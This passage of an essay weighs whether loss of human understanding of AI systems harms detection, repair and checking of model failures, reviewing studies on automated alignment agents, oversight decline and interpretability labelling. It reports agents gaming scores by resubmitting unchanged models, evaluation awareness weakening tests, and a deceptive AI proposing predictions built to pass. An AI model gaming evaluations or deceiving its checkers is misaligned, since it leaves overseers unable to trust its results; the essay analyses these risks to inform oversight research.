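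Detection also depended on reliable statistics of normal activations. All 12 faults the agent missed were in models without them, where a small loss of accuracy looked like chance. The agent also had trouble telling when a repair was complete. In models with two faults, it often repaired the larger one and attributed the remaining loss to noise or unusual data. On two of the models, it missed a flipped filter behind a scrambled layer in all 12 runs.

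All of these faults were distortions of a sound model, and most had an exact inverse. A tendency to flatter users has no such inverse, so the experiment is better evidence about faults like the office assistant's than about misbehaviour a model learns in training.

### Can trial and error replace a cause?

Critics can point out that many past repairs needed only more data or a filter. Agents strengthen this objection because they can try far more repairs than people. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. They proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes, received its scores on three to five safety benchmarks, and repeated this cycle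 for up to 48 hours. The researchers rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general ability.

For all ten failures, the best-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The agents beat the best ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures that the researchers had proposed ideas for. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers had at most eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Still, starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

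So for a known failure with good tests, a search can often replace an explanation, but somebody has to supply the tests. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. The researchers had chosen several benchmarks that measured each failure in different ways. The jailbreak tests, for instance, used a nonsense suffix, a role-play and a rewording. Choosing them required knowing how each failure varies. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to optimise if a failure is unknown. They also did not test whether the repairs survive extensive further training.

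A monitor also found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. None of the cheating attempts became a reported method. *EvalRx* (2026), an open-source system for diagnosis and repair, guards against lucky scores by accepting a repair only after it has also worked on data held back from the search. This rule is sound, but the office assistant's patch would have passed if the held-back data contained only user instructions.

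The objection therefore weakens the claim about repair and leaves the claim about checking mostly intact.

### Failures that nobody sees

A more serious objection is that the most dangerous failures may be hidden, in which case losing understanding would hurt detection first. If the office assistant forgot a rule against sending customer records to outside suppliers, users might not notice, and nobody would begin a repair. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) warns that an organisation that no longer understands its systems may be unable to tell that something has gone wrong. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that researchers who do less hands-on work could lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors.

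People can find many hidden failures without explaining the model. They can read its written reasoning, watch what it does, or prompt it in unusual ways, which worked better in Sheshadri and colleagues' audits than examining the model's internals. In a personal comment, Jordan Taylor of the UK AI Security Institute wrote that people using present methods can usually catch models that deliberately misbehave, and can usually find a planted goal if the model is aware of having it. Failures the model is unaware of, such as misbehaviour that appears only under particular conditions, are much harder to catch.

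These methods may not keep working. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues published *Loss of Oversight*, a report for the institute based on a literature review and 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, charities and universities. It identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse. Today's methods depend on properties that models happen to have, such as reasoning in readable text and a limited ability to game tests. Evaluation awareness is already weakening some tests. The report concludes that the basis for current oversight is likely to weaken unless developers act, and that newer methods are not yet ready to compensate.

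The experts disagreed about some of the most important possibilities, including whether models that reason entirely in their internal states will replace those that write out their reasoning. UK AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, adds that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because nobody routinely tracks many of the relevant properties. The report is a forecast based largely on expert judgement, so it provides only a rough idea of how likely these outcomes are.

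The report's findings also complicate the argument, because an AI-designed architecture could stop producing readable reasoning even if engineers understood every line of its code. Detection would then get worse first, from a loss of evidence rather than of understanding. Developers could prevent this by rejecting such architectures, and the report recommends preserving text-based reasoning and memory where possible.

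So the objection mostly succeeds for hidden failures. The argument for an asymmetry covers failures that show in a model's outputs, and nobody knows how much of the total danger comes from those failures.

### Could AI systems do the understanding?

If AI systems can explain and repair faults better than people, losing human understanding might make repair better. Li and colleagues' experiment gives some support for this. In one test, they had raised a constant in an object detector so that it too often classified objects as background. The detector computes a score for each class, including a constant b_k, and turns the scores into probabilities p_k. For a training example whose correct class is y, the slope of the loss is

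∂ℓ/∂b_k = p_k − 1 if k = y, and p_k otherwise

The probabilities add up to 1, so these slopes add up to zero, and ordinary gradient descent doesn't change the sum of the constants, which starts close to zero. The researchers had added 6 to the background class's constant. Two of the three agents noticed that the sum was 6.03 and that the excess was all in the background class, and they subtracted it without using any labelled images.

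An engineer who couldn't have come up with this explanation can still confirm it with a few lines of algebra. As long as AI systems give explanations like this one, people can understand a fault again once the systems have diagnosed it. This becomes difficult when an explanation is too long to follow or there are too many to read.

Interpretability researchers already have that problem. Sparse autoencoders can produce hundreds of thousands of features, so researchers use language models to explain the features and to grade the explanations. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined what such a process misses. They took 16,384 features from the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. Three language models explained each feature, and automated scores measured how well each explanation matched the texts that activate the feature. Three interpretability researchers then each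 spent about two hours checking features with a visual tool and gave final labels to between 85 and 106 of them. A classifier extended their judgements to the rest.

The most common failure was a noisy feature, one that responds to texts with nothing in common, so no explanation of it can be right. The table shows results on 233 features that at least one expert had labelled by hand. F1, averaged here over five categories, runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

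| Method | Noisy features recognised | Well-explained features recognised | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated scores alone | 10% | 84% | 0.36 |
| One expert plus classifier | 67% to 87% | 55% to 75% | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Three experts combined | not given | not given | 0.62 |

The automated process passed 58% of the noisy features as well explained. The experts caught most of them, but they also rejected more of the good explanations than it did. The experts' own labels scored 0.60 to 0.65, while the labels the classifier copied from them scored only 0.23 to 0.29, so human checking lost much of its value when automation extended it to thousands of features.

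The study was small, and its reference labels were not independent, because one of the paper's authors assigned them with help from Claude Opus 4.8. The automated process also relied on fixed score thresholds and on language models much weaker than those of late 2026, so a stronger system might have recognised the noise. The result supports checking AI explanations against something outside the process that produced them more than it supports the view that people will always be the better judges.

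Other evidence suggests that agents are weaker at judging work than at doing it. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work the agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents had six days to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The original authors reviewed the resulting papers and rejected both. The agents' own reviews had raised many of the same problems, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. The test covered only two cases, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers.

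People can sometimes check work they can't follow by comparing it with something they trust. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes an AI-assisted rewrite of a program that maps genetic sequences. The team ran the old and new versions on 10,000 short sequences, and the results agreed in more than 99.8% of cases. This check works because a rewrite should give the same results as the original. When a new model's results differ from its predecessor's, the difference could be a fault or the improvement it was built to make.

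The remaining option is for developers to have the AI system make predictions and then test them, as the engineers did with the office assistant's memory. Testing predictions requires much less knowledge than finding the explanation. But developers still need to know enough to choose predictions that would probably fail if the explanation were wrong, because a deceptive AI system could suggest ones that would succeed anyway. So AI explanations could make up for most of the loss in repair, but for less of the loss in checking.

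### How much is there to lose?

A final objection is that people never understood deep learning well enough for the loss to matter much. Orgad and colleagues concede that developers still align models mainly through fine-tuning and data curation. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits to test whether staff understand their own work, but even these would not require anyone to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour.

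This is largely true of mechanism-level understanding. But most of the successful repairs, such as those for vanishing gradients and attention sinks, used knowledge of the design or the data. People still have this kind of knowledge, and they would lose it if they let agents choose the data and write the training code and didn't read the results themselves.

The proposed audits would test that knowledge. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research and question the people responsible, who would have to explain its design, code and process without help from AI. If they couldn't, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work. If staff fail to understand a quarter of their projects, auditing 17 projects at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one they don't understand, since 1 − 0.75^17 is about 0.99. If they fail to understand only 5%, it takes 90 audits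 for the same chance.

No AI company appears to have adopted such audits, and they would take up time that researchers are already short of. They also work only while people are able to understand a design if they try. Once only AI systems can understand it, a failed audit would stop the project and no one would have a way to pass.
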